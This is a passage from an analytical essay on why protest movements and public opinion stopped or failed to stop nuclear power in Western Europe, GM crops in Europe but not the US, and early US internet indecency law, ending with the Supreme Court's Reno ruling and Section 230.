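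The most serious weakness is that Kolb had to decide for himself what protest had prevented. He treated a reactor as built if it ran for a while and then closed for purely technical or economic reasons, but he describes no similar test for reactors that companies cancelled before they ran. By the end of 1982 American utilities had cancelled 100 of their 251 reactors, or 40%, the same as his score for the United States. So the score can't have left out many of the reactors that utilities cancelled because demand had fallen or money had run short. He made the opposite choice for France, giving it a score of 0 even though its president had cancelled a plant that local people were fighting.

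### Plogoff, and who deserves the credit

François Mitterrand's new Socialist government cancelled the reactors planned at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, in June 1981, a month after he won the presidency. Local resistance there had been persistent. The government cut the rest of France's nuclear programme only slightly, and Kolb attributes the cut to an expected surplus of electricity rather than to protest. The government also allowed local votes on future plants, but according to Kitschelt, regional bodies could overrule them, and uncooperative regions faced threats of economic hardship.

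By 1981 the French national movement was weak. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people had marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville, in south-eastern France, and the movement lost much of its credibility when the march ended in a battle with the police. Its main problem, though, was that political elites did not split over nuclear power. The Socialists couldn't agree on whether they wanted it, so the parties argued about who should own the industry and who should profit from it. Supporters of nuclear power also outnumbered opponents by an average of 14 percentage points.

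The American sociologist James Jasper and others have questioned whether anti-nuclear movements caused the reductions in other countries either. On this view, governments and utilities dropped reactors mainly for economic reasons, and the movements got the credit. Ireland's plan for a plant at Carnsore Point fits this view quite well. The state electricity company put the plan on hold after the oil crisis because demand had stagnated, before an organised movement existed. The government revived it in 1977. About 15,000 people came to a protest festival near the site the next year, and in May 1980 the main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power. The energy minister postponed the plant that same month, and nobody revived it. Protest played some part in this, but stagnant demand had already stopped the plan once without it.

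Kolb answers that the movements were partly responsible for the economics, because the delays they caused gave demand forecasts time to fall. He is probably right that things would have gone differently without opponents, but, as in the American case, nobody has measured how much of the delay they caused.

Denmark's decision is a better test because it is harder to explain by economic trouble. One of the country's two big electricity companies announced plans in 1973 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and the government supported them. Campaigners asked for a public debate before any decision, which was easier for politicians to accept than a ban, and parliament agreed to wait. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how strong the opposition was and declared that nuclear power could come only with broad public support, although his party officially favoured it.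 The government stopped the nuclear part of its energy plan, and in the 1980s parliament formally gave up nuclear power.

### Austria votes on a finished plant

Unlike Jørgensen's government, Austria's had a completed reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and wanted to run it. The ruling Social Democrats called a referendum for November 1978, expecting to win. They lost by 50.47% to 49.53%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The next month parliament passed a law that banned nuclear power plants unless a referendum approved them, and Zwentendorf has never run.

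Cost can't explain why the Zwentendorf plant never opened, since the government had already paid for it and wanted to use it. The result depended heavily on party politics. The conservative opposition took no official position, but most of its leaders, including the chairman, publicly argued for a "no" vote. Kolb thinks it extremely likely that the plant would have opened if they hadn't, and he calls the result something of an accident. A swing of half a percentage point would have reversed it. The case supports his view that a split among elites matters, but it hardly shows that public hostility can generally stop projects that have already been paid for.

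### Germany, from Wyhl to the last reactor

West Germany's opponents of nuclear power also won, but it took them nearly fifty years and several changes of government. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in the wine country of the south-west. Police removed them, but within days several thousand people reoccupied the site. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government and the builders agreed to halt work.

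The occupation had little effect on national politics. All the parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 federal election campaign, and voters ranked it low among their concerns. Shortly after the election, the authorities announced a permit for a plant at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, but only after the builders had brought in equipment overnight under police protection. Two weeks later 10,000 people demonstrated there, and many of them fought the police. Nuclear power became the top national news story, and state branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Liberals, began to oppose it. Kolb sees this as evidence that a movement can help to create the split among elites that it needs.

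The split changed how courts ruled. While the parties agreed about nuclear power, judges rejected every anti-nuclear suit. From 1975 their rulings became inconsistent, and in 1977 they halted work at Brokdorf and three other sites. Normally the authorities could let building continue during a lawsuit by declaring it in the public interest. The judges in the Brokdorf case cited conflicting statements by politicians and questioned how a court could know what the public interest was. Opponents were also helped by a 1976 amendment to the atomic energy law, which required every necessary precaution in the light of current science and left judges to decide what that meant.

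Politicians and courts then turned to nuclear waste, requiring a place to put it before new plants could proceed. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, written at the time, describes the result as a de facto moratorium. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before the courts cancelled its permit. The lawsuits' larger effect was to make officials slow and careful, because officials wanted permits that would survive a challenge. One 1981 estimate put the cost of German nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per unit, against 6.1 without delays from court orders and changing safety rules. The estimate appeared in the nuclear industry's own magazine, so it may well be too high.

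The German movement also produced a political party, the Greens. They won only a few per cent of the vote at first, about the same as French ecologists, but Germany's proportional voting system and many state elections gave a small share of the vote more weight. Within ten months the Greens had altered the outcome of several elections, and in 1983 they entered the federal parliament. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats also came out for abandoning nuclear power, and the two parties formed a national government in 1998. Their phase-out law of 2002, passed 27 years after Wyhl, banned new plants and limited existing ones to about 32 years of operation each. The government had first negotiated its terms with the power companies.

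Angela Merkel's centre-right government partly reversed Germany's nuclear phase-out in 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest German reactors to shut. Later that month, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, to lead a state government for the first time. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

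The Fukushima accident changed little in several other countries. According to Graham (2014), in *Atomkraft, Nein Danke*, an undergraduate thesis on the German decision, France and the United States made a few safety reforms and kept their policies, and Britain approved a new plant four months after the meltdown. Japan's government planned to end nuclear power by 2040 and then wavered. Graham argues that Germany reacted differently because it already had a mass movement, a strong Green party and ten years' experience of a phase-out law. This is convincing for Germany, but two other countries also turned against nuclear power. Italy's voters rejected a return to it by a huge margin in June 2011, and Switzerland's government decided not to replace its reactors when they wore out. In Kolb's index, these are the only two of the 18 countries where ordinary voters can force a national referendum.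 The accident seems to have led to restrictions mainly where opponents already had a way to use it, such as a strong party or a referendum.

The German closures are also hard to explain by cost. The reactors were already running, and their owners wanted to keep them open. The companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Cost mattered more for the reactors that Germany never started. After the 1977 halt, companies began only three more plants, all of which they completed. Those three were the last to close, on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut off much of Germany's gas. By then polls showed that most Germans opposed shutting them, and some other countries were already reversing their phase-outs.

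## Why did genetically modified crops stall in Europe and spread in the United States?

Germany closed its reactors because parliament voted to. Genetically modified (GM) crops also needed official permission, but in Europe supermarkets had to accept them too, and a supermarket can refuse a product overnight without any law.

A GM crop carries genetic material that scientists have inserted directly into its DNA. Most GM crops that farmers grow have one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. Bt plants make their own insecticide, using a gene from a soil bacterium.

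Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, with 1.7 million hectares worldwide. The total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares in 2024 (Seed World, *Adoption Record*, 2025), and more than 90% of American maize, cotton and soybeans are now GM (USDA, *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*). The whole European Union planted about 70,000 hectares in 2024, according to the French food safety agency ANSES, nearly all of it in Spain. The EU allows farmers to grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize called MON810.

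Europe kept GM crops out of its own fields and GM ingredients off its store shelves, but it still uses GM crops grown in other countries. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a US government report on Spain, describes livestock farmers who rely heavily on imported GM soya.

### A food scare and a cargo of soya

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Officials had spent years calling British beef safe. The scare did not immediately turn shoppers against GM food, though. That summer two British chains were selling purée made from GM tomatoes, in cans labelled as containing genetically altered tomatoes. It outsold every competitor, according to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (2018). It was also about 18% cheaper by weight,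 according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

Shoppers could choose whether to buy the purée, but they could hardly avoid genetically modified soya. In April 1996 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a herbicide-tolerant soybean made by the American company Monsanto. American suppliers mixed it with ordinary beans, and the first cargoes reached Germany and the Netherlands in early November, as The Independent's *Row deepens over genetic engineering* (1996) reported. Manufacturers put soya in hundreds of foods, including bread, margarine and chocolate.

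Food companies objected within weeks. The German branches of Unilever and Nestlé promised not to use that year's American crop, and the two biggest Swiss food retailers demanded that American exporters identify the GM beans, according to Down To Earth's *Mean bean* (1996). Sainsbury's and Asda in Britain began looking for unmodified supplies.

In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of member states. Critics accused the Commission of repeating its offence over British beef during the BSE crisis (Levidow and Toke, *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, 2008). In both cases officials vouched for the safety of food that the public could not check, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

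Opposition to GM food rose in every EU country between 1996 and 1999. The table shows figures from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, as reproduced by Mohorčich. The last column, from Guerrero's list, shows which countries later used a 2015 law to keep GM crops out of their fields.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Restricted planting under the 2015 law? |
|---|---|---|---|
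| Greece | 51% | 81% | Yes |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | Yes |
| France | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | Yes |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | No |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | In part |
| Italy | 39% | Over half | Yes |
| Britain | 33% | Just over half | In part |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | Yes |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | No |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | No |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | No |
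| Spain | 20% | 30% | No |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | Yes |

Opinion did not recover much afterwards. Only 27% of Europeans viewed GM food positively in 2005, and 23% in 2010 (Stephan 2012, *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*).

### The supermarkets withdraw

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, moved first, promising in March 1998 that from May its own-label food would contain no GM ingredients. According to FWi's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998), its suppliers, mainly in the United States, had agreed to keep ordinary soybeans separate. Safeway, a larger rival, said it would label GM products and go on selling them. Iceland's founder, Malcolm Walker, was a long-standing member of Greenpeace and later described the pledge as very much a personal decision. His convictions probably explain why Iceland was first, but they can't explain why other chains followed.

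The larger chains followed a year later, in 1999, although the government had not restricted any of the ingredients they were removing. Marks & Spencer, which sold only its own brand of food, withdrew GM ingredients while insisting that the technology had a place, and Sainsbury's followed within weeks. Tesco and Unilever did the same in late April. Waugh (1999), in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*, reported that their announcements came hours after a British cabinet minister, Jack Cunningham, had defended GM food to a parliamentary committee and complained of media hysteria.

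Most supermarket customers had not asked for GM food to be removed. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers demanded the change, but when the Lords asked how many, it turned out to be a rather small percentage. Tesco's own survey found that one in four customers wanted GM products off the shelves, according to FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). But even fewer people were asking for GM food. Tesco's technical director said customers saw no new benefit in it, so a chain could drop it and disappoint almost no one.

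Dropping GM ingredients was also cheap. Tesco had found them in just over 150 of its 20,000 own-brand products. Chains from six countries, including Carrefour in France and Migros in Switzerland, formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain, and most retailers charged no more for the non-GM products. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, think that part of the purpose was to avoid competing over who was most thoroughly GM-free. They also stress the growth of own-brand food. These products carry the supermarket's name, so shoppers who object to an ingredient can blame the supermarket rather than a manufacturer.

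The withdrawal then spread to countries where only a minority objected. In Spain, where 30% of people opposed GM food in 1999, French retailers owned all or part of three of the largest chains and extended their non-GM policy to them. By early 2000, Spanish food retailers had adopted the policy too. In the Netherlands, where 25% opposed GM food in 1999, the biggest retailers asked their suppliers to label any GM ingredient, and most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid the label.

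### Governments stop approving

European governments were turning against GM crops at the same time. Under a 1990 EU directive, a company needed only one approval to sell a GM crop in every member state. A committee of national representatives voted on each application. Approval required 62 of 87 votes, and larger countries had more votes. If the committee could not agree, the application went to a meeting of ministers. If the ministers also failed to decide, the Commission could approve the crop itself.

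Under this system, European regulators approved 18 GM organisms between 1994 and 1998. The last were two carnations, in October 1998. Regulators then approved no more for over five years, although no law had changed.

According to Mohorčich, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth worked with officials in countries that were already doubtful about genetically modified crops, such as Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. They supplied those officials with scientific papers and experts, which made it easier to raise objections and ask for more data. Each request slowed a company's application for approval. One activist remembered the applications as sketchy and easy to criticise.

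Small countries could delay approvals, but stopping them altogether required a large country to change sides, as France did. It first led the way on approving a GM oilseed rape, then blocked it. In 1998 it also suspended maize that the EU had already cleared, which the EU's highest court later ruled it had no right to do.

In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Those five countries held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block an application. Six more governments called for a thoroughly precautionary approach.

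The Commission could still have approved crops itself, as it had with the maize in 1997, but it left the applications waiting. *Chronology*, a Canadian government summary of the dispute, records that the Commission admitted the moratorium had no legal basis. A spokeswoman called it "a political problem", and the commissioner responsible for food safety said the issue was consumer choice rather than public health. One diplomat told The Independent that nobody announced the halt formally because governments could hardly declare that they would not apply the law. Because the restriction was only de facto, the companies had no law to challenge.

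### New laws, a trade ruling and an opt-out

The governments had said they were waiting for stricter rules, but they kept adding conditions. Directive 2001/18 took effect in October 2002, with tougher risk assessment and monitoring of crops after they went on sale. The labelling law was unfinished, so approvals did not resume. In December 2002 Denmark also asked for an environmental liability law, and in January 2003 nine governments demanded rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, predicted that some countries would "move the goal posts and find another obstacle".

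The labelling and tracing laws passed in 2003 and took effect the following year. They covered food and animal feed made from GM crops, but not meat, milk or eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed. In May 2004, after ministers had again failed to decide, the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for food use. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reported this as the first new approval since 1998.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006, its panel ruled that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, though the EU had denied this. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found undue delay in 24 of 27 applications. It also found that six countries' bans on crops the EU had already approved lacked proper risk assessments. The ruling left the EU's approval system in place.

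Little changed on farms. In 2005 environment ministers from 22 countries voted to keep the national bans, and the Commission's later attempts to force governments to repeal them also failed. By December 2010 the EU had authorised 34 GM products since the dispute began, but only one was a new crop for European farmers to grow, a potato called Amflora that its maker soon withdrew.

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make governments allow GM crops to be grown in their countries. A new directive gave legal backing to a halt that had begun without a law. It allowed each member state to restrict or ban cultivation on its own territory, even of a crop that the EU had judged safe, and 19 of the 28 countries did so for all or part of theirs.

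Those national decisions matched public opinion more closely than the supermarkets' decisions had. Of the five countries with the least opposition in 1999, all but the Netherlands left planting legal in 2015. Sweden was the only one of the ten most opposed countries to do so. The poll came sixteen years before the law, and governments can influence opinion as well as follow it, so this is weak evidence that opinion caused the decisions. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that ministers simply ignored their voters.

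Seven of the nine countries that left planting legal grow no GM crops. The only seed available, MON810 maize, protects against one pest, the corn borer, which is a serious problem in parts of Spain but much less serious further north. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and expects no new GM crop to reach Spanish farmers within five years. The restrictions have lasted so long that hardly anyone is developing GM seed for Europe.

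### How a refusal in a shop reached the seed makers

The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro developed her argument about industry structure in a later book, which Mohorčich summarises. They start with the supply chain, in which seed makers sell to farmers, farmers to grain handlers, handlers to food processors, and processors to supermarkets. When supermarkets or processors refuse a crop, demand falls for the firms that supply them, all the way back to the seed makers.

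Twenty years of mergers had left Europe with a few large supermarket chains that competed fiercely, often over quality. The chains were big enough to dictate ingredients to their suppliers, and because they were competing, none wanted to be the last to sell a product that campaigners were attacking. They could also buy unmodified soya elsewhere, so they did not need the seed makers, and many had come to see Monsanto as arrogant and a liability. In the United States, the large firms were mostly grain handlers and processors, and retailers were more scattered.

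The refusal did reach suppliers and farmers. German retailers told French farmers that they would not buy GM maize. The Dutch dairy organisation, worried about foreign customers, effectively rejected herbicide-tolerant maize as cattle feed. In February 2000 the supermarket chain Iceland promised meat from animals raised without GM feed, and FWi's *Iceland pledge on GM feed* (2000) reported that the chain meant this as a warning to American farmers who were choosing seed for the spring. According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture in the late 1990s or sold their farm divisions.

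Seed makers lost much less than this suggests. The area under GM crops worldwide grew by 44% in 1999, at the height of the withdrawals, and by another 11% in 2000. The main reason is that most of the world's soya and maize goes into animal feed. Separating GM grain from ordinary grain is much harder in those quantities, and European law did not require a label on meat from animals that ate GM feed. British supermarkets promised for about a decade that their pork and poultry came from animals that ate none. Asda dropped the promise in 2010, and by 2013 every large chain except Waitrose had done the same. There was no sign that customers noticed, according to an article in The Conversation.

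As Schurman's argument would predict, refusal lasted where it was cheap and shoppers could see the result, and it lapsed where it was expensive and shoppers could not see the result.

Her argument explains less well why Europe stopped approving GM crops. National bans began in 1997, and the approvals committee passed its last GM plant in March 1998, the month of Iceland's pledge and about a year before the other big chains acted. Supermarkets kept GM ingredients out of European food, but they cannot have started the political halt that kept GM crops out of European fields, because it came before most of them acted.

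### Why American farmers kept planting

The American rules dated from before any GM crop was on sale. In its *Statement of Policy* (1992), the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most American food, put GM foods under the same rules as food from any other new plant variety, based on the food's content rather than the method of breeding. According to Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy*, a law-school text, the agency presumed that GM foods were "generally recognised as safe", so they needed no approval as additives and companies did not have to submit them for review before selling them. The EU's 1990 directive, by contrast, made genetic modification itself the reason for scrutiny.

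The FDA also decided against a special label, reasoning that shoppers had never been entitled to know how a breeder had developed a plant. American law required no GM labels for roughly another two decades. In Europe, labels made it easy for supermarkets to withdraw GM products. Without required labels, an American supermarket could promise to be free of GM ingredients only by paying for a separate supply chain.

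The science behind the FDA's 1992 policy was less settled than the policy implied. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration’s Genetically Engineered*, points out that the FDA knew gene insertion could cause unintended changes, but the agency could not identify a way for producers to screen for unexpected allergens or toxins. The FDA now cites more than 25 years of experience in which GM foods as a class have proved no riskier than other foods. That experience supports the decision, but regulators did not have it in 1992.

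Elected politicians played little part after that. Officials at three agencies handled each crop, and Stephan notes that a simple notification was often enough. American states had almost no say, whereas EU member states voted on every application. A European opponent could therefore persuade a minister that voters disliked a crop, while an American opponent would have had to persuade a scientific agency that it was dangerous.

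Companies sold the seed to farmers, who liked it because herbicide-tolerant varieties made weeding simpler. These varieties' share of American soybeans rose from 17% in 1997 to 68% in 2001, while European supermarkets were removing genetically modified products from their shelves. Most of the genetically modified crop became animal feed, oil or processed ingredients such as corn syrup, so shoppers never saw it sold under its own name.

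The activist Jeremy Rifkin and others had been campaigning against genetic engineering in the United States since the 1970s. But when Americans were asked open questions about what food labels should add, only 1–2% mentioned GM ingredients. In 2000, a GM maize called StarLink, approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. The discovery started a debate about keeping crops separate, but most people soon lost interest. Although the scandal had the features of a focusing event, including a sudden discovery and a familiar product, Americans mostly continued to trust their regulators.

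### Potatoes and wheat

American companies also rejected some GM crops, and they were worried about customers' reactions before the European campaign began. Chinese farmers began growing a virus-resistant GM tobacco in 1992, but it disappeared between 1995 and 1997 because tobacco buyers, especially American cigarette manufacturers, feared that smokers would reject it.

The clearest American case is Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which made its own insecticide against the Colorado potato beetle. It went on sale in the mid-1990s, approved by the same agencies that had cleared GM soybeans. Restaurant chains and catering companies then told farmers they feared campaigns that would describe their french fries as GM food. Growers who could not sell to the big buyers of fries had little reason to plant the potato, and Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001. A new insecticide that worked well against the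 beetle had reached the market at about the same time as NewLeaf, and this may also have contributed. The buyers' refusal was probably decisive, but growers could easily do without the potato.

Monsanto developed herbicide-tolerant wheat for North America, but it never reached farmers. North America exports a large part of its wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe warned that they would buy elsewhere, so the company shelved the crop in 2004. Stephan reports that legislators in California, Arkansas and Missouri also acted against GM rice to reassure export customers in Asia, so these restrictions protected farmers' sales more than they answered public anger.

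In 1999 the snack maker Frito-Lay and the baby-food makers Gerber and Heinz also switched away from GM ingredients for fear of a backlash. But public hostility did not cause every GM product's failure. The Flavr Savr tomato, the first GM food to go on sale, sold well with a prominent label and failed because its maker could not grow and ship it cheaply enough.

Americans eat GM maize and soya in huge quantities, but mostly as oil, syrup or meat from animals that ate them. Crops that people eat more or less whole, such as potatoes, wheat and rice, have largely stayed unmodified. American shoppers were not much angrier about GM potatoes than about GM soybeans, but a handful of chains bought the potatoes, sold the fries under their own names and could get ordinary potatoes at the same price.

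### Scares, institutions, culture and protection

One popular alternative to Schurman's account blames BSE and other food scandals for destroying trust in regulators just as GM food arrived. A spokeswoman for British retailers made this argument at the time, contrasting Americans' faith in the FDA with the distrust that food crises had left in Britain. But polls don't support the simplest version of this explanation. Britain was the centre of the BSE crisis, yet later in 1996 its opposition to GM food was lower than that of eight other EU countries. Stephan adds that most Europeans already thought the technology harmful before the scandals. He suspects that disliking a technology often leads people to distrust whoever approves it, rather than the other way round.

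The scare may still have amplified British opposition, which rose by about 20 points in the next three years. Polls that question different people each time can't show whether it did. Researchers would need surveys that followed the same people from before March 1996, to see whether those who lost faith in regulators were the ones who turned against GM food.

An institutional explanation based on the voting rules accounts very well for how five governments could stop approvals for fifteen countries. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, a study of how European consumer groups beat the Commission, also argues that peculiar circumstances made their victory possible and that shifts in world farm markets would make it harder to repeat. However, the same institutions approved 18 GM organisms between 1994 and 1998. Unchanged rules can explain why a change in public mood had such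 large effects, but not what caused the change.

Stephan attributes the difference to culture. He argues that Europeans see farmland as part of their landscape and food as part of who they are, so GM crops offended moral convictions that safety tests could not address. Americans, in his account, reserve their reverence for national parks and want food to be cheap and convenient. Vermont fits his theory, because it has small European-style farms and its legislature was unusually hostile to GM crops. Stephan acknowledges that Spain and Portugal do not fit, since both have strong food traditions but had little public argument about GM food. The success of the labelled GM tomato purée in 1996 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a deep moral objection should have applied to tomatoes as well as soya. A proper test would have to measure attitudes to food and farming from before 1996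 and check whether they predicted which countries later turned hostile, because it is too easy to describe a culture after the event in a way that fits the outcome.

The least persuasive rival explanation is protectionism, that European farmers and chemical companies wanted to keep American products out. European firms such as Bayer and Syngenta were developing GM seeds themselves and lost out when their home market closed. Most French farmers at first saw the technology as an advantage. Protection did play some part in Italy, where a union of a million mostly small farmers campaigned against GM crops and parliament worried that the crops would displace local specialities. If protection were the main motive, bans should have been strictest on crops where Europeans compete with imports, and farm groups should have lobbied for restrictions before consumers turned hostile. Stephan finds that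 in most countries consumer hostility came first and turned farmers against the crops.

Comparisons within each continent are more informative than these contrasts between continents. American GM potatoes and soybeans faced the same regulators, culture and level of trust, yet the soybeans thrived and the potatoes failed. Spain and France had very different levels of public hostility, but supermarkets in both countries dropped GM ingredients. Both comparisons favour Schurman's explanation of what reaches the shelf, though voting rules and public opinion better explain what farmers may plant.

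### The five conditions on each side of the Atlantic

| Condition | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Elite split | Yes. Governments defied the Commission, and France changed sides | Little in Washington; some in New England |
| Small sunk investment | Yes. Almost no farmers had planted GM crops by 1998 | Only at first; most soybeans were GM by 2001 |
| Access points | Many, because each government had a vote and could ban crops at home | Few, because federal agencies decided |
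| Intermediary buyer that could refuse | Yes, for food; only for a time for animal feed | Yes for potatoes and wheat, no for feed maize and soya |
| High salience | Yes, from late 1996 | A brief peak around 2001 and 2002 |

All five conditions held in Europe, so it is impossible to tell from Europe alone which of them were necessary. The American genetically modified potato failed with no elite split, no friendly access point and little public anger. An intermediary buyer can therefore be enough by itself to stop a product, though not to produce a law.

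A utility that abandons a half-built reactor loses billions, but a farmer buys seed every year and can go back to the ordinary kind the next spring. The heavy investment is in the seed makers' research and in the silos, barges and ships that carry the grain. Because that system mixes all the grain together, GM soya was expensive to remove from American food. To drop GM potatoes, growers only had to order different seed.

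## Why did alarm about the early internet produce so little lasting law?

Americans alarmed by online pornography got a law much faster than European opponents of GM crops, who waited sixteen years for a law to back the halt they had already won in practice. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act (CDA) in February 1996, about a year after Senator James Exon proposed it. But in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions, which made it a crime to let children see indecent material online. One section that survived protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post.

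### The Senate votes, then the magazine arrives

About 14% of American adults were online in 1995, so most people knew the internet only by reputation. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, collected pornographic pictures from the internet in a blue binder and invited other senators to look through it. On 14 June 1995 the Senate adopted his proposal to restrict indecent material online by 84 to 16.

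The Senate voted on the Communications Decency Act (CDA) before *Time* magazine published its 3 July cover story, "Cyberporn", so the story can't explain the vote. Accounts of the CDA often blame the law on the research behind that story, a bad study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm had surveyed 917,410 images, stories and other items, and the *Georgetown Law Journal* published the results.

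The story did help the campaign afterwards. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa used Rimm's findings to argue for a bill of his own. Elmer-DeWitt (2015), who wrote the cover story, recalls that Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition, a conservative religious group, cited them too.

The best-known number was that 83.5% of the digitised pictures on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards, were pornographic. *Census and Property*, an essay on how *Time* described the threat, contrasts this with a more reasonable estimate of about 0.5% of all internet communications. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the first covers only pictures on Usenet, which was one part of the internet. But a reader of *Time*'s cover story could easily have taken 83.5% as a fact about the whole internet.

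Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described a worse problem in an article that EFF keeps online. Most of Rimm's data came from 68 "adult" bulletin boards, which were private dial-up services, and Godwin wrote that generalising from them was like judging all print by the adult bookshops of Times Square. According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had told *Time* before the story ran that she had strong reservations about the method. Three weeks after the cover, *Time* published an article on the dispute over the study.

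The study's collapse had no visible effect in Congress. In December 1995, the House members negotiating the final text voted by a one-vote margin to use the Senate's broad term "indecent" instead of the narrower "harmful to minors".

### Two answers in one Act

Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, called Exon's approach a violation of free speech. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, offered an alternative that left it to companies and parents to screen material.

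They were reacting to a court ruling of May 1995. Prodigy, an online service, removed offensive messages from its boards, and an investment firm sued it over one it had left up. A New York judge held that because Prodigy edited its boards, it was responsible for what appeared there, as a newspaper is. An earlier court had ruled that a rival, CompuServe, wasn't liable because it didn't check messages. Companies that wanted to avoid lawsuits therefore had good reason to stop removing anything.

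Cox and Wyden's proposal, now known as Section 230, reversed that incentive. It barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others posted, and it protected services that removed material in good faith. The House adopted it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4.

The negotiators then put both proposals into the same law. The CDA was one part of a huge telecommunications bill that telephone and cable companies had wanted for years, and few members of Congress were willing to vote against it. Senator Patrick Leahy, who thought the indecency provisions were too broad, did vote against it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. President Clinton signed the bill on 8 February 1996, and thousands of websites turned their pages black in protest.

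### What the Supreme Court objected to

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the same day. A second suit, led by the American Library Association, included America Online, CompuServe, Microsoft and Apple among the plaintiffs. A court in Philadelphia blocked the indecency provisions in June 1996, and the government appealed in the name of the attorney general, Janet Reno.

The Communications Decency Act (CDA) threatened up to two years in prison for knowingly sending an "indecent" message to anyone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. People could defend themselves by showing they had checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card.

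Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that online speech deserved full constitutional protection, so the government had to show that a law restricting it went no further than necessary. The government had relied on a case that let it restrict indecent language on the radio. Stevens replied that radio was different because it had few frequencies, a long history of regulation and listeners who might come across a programme by accident. The internet had no shortage of space, and people rarely reached sexual material without looking for it.

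The CDA failed partly because it was vague. It did not define "indecent" or "patently offensive", and people who face prison for guessing wrong tend to say less. Stevens gave the example of a parent who emails information about birth control to their 17-year-old at college, and who could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive.

The CDA also restricted what adults could say to each other. In 1997 nobody in a chat room or discussion board could check the age of everyone reading, and credit-card checks cost more than most non-commercial sites could pay. A speaker who knew that one minor was present would have had to stop talking to all the adults. According to Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, protecting children was a legitimate aim, but the government could have pursued it by "less restrictive means". The most obvious was software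 that parents could install at home.

The government argued finally that indecency was frightening people away from the internet. Stevens replied that the internet was growing phenomenally without the law.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with most of this, but for a different reason, which mattered later. She thought Congress was trying to create adults-only zones online, as cities do with adult cinemas. Such zones are lawful if adults can get in and children can't. In 1997 the technology to tell them apart was not widely available, so her objection could lapse once it was.

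### Why Section 230 survived

Nobody had asked the Court to remove Section 230. The case concerned two other provisions of the Act, as the opinion states at the start (U.S. Supreme Court, *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA*, 1997). Section 230 punishes no speech, so the ACLU had no reason to attack it, and the companies that joined the library association's suit benefited from it.

The compromise had both burdened and protected the industry, and after *Reno* only the protection remained. Five months later, a federal appeals court made that protection broader than its wording required. An anonymous hoaxer had posted messages on America Online offering T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man. Zeran received threats, complained to the company and sued because it was slow to act. The court held that Section 230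 protected America Online even after it knew about the messages. Other courts followed, and for two decades most lawsuits over users' posts ended before trial.

### The laws that followed

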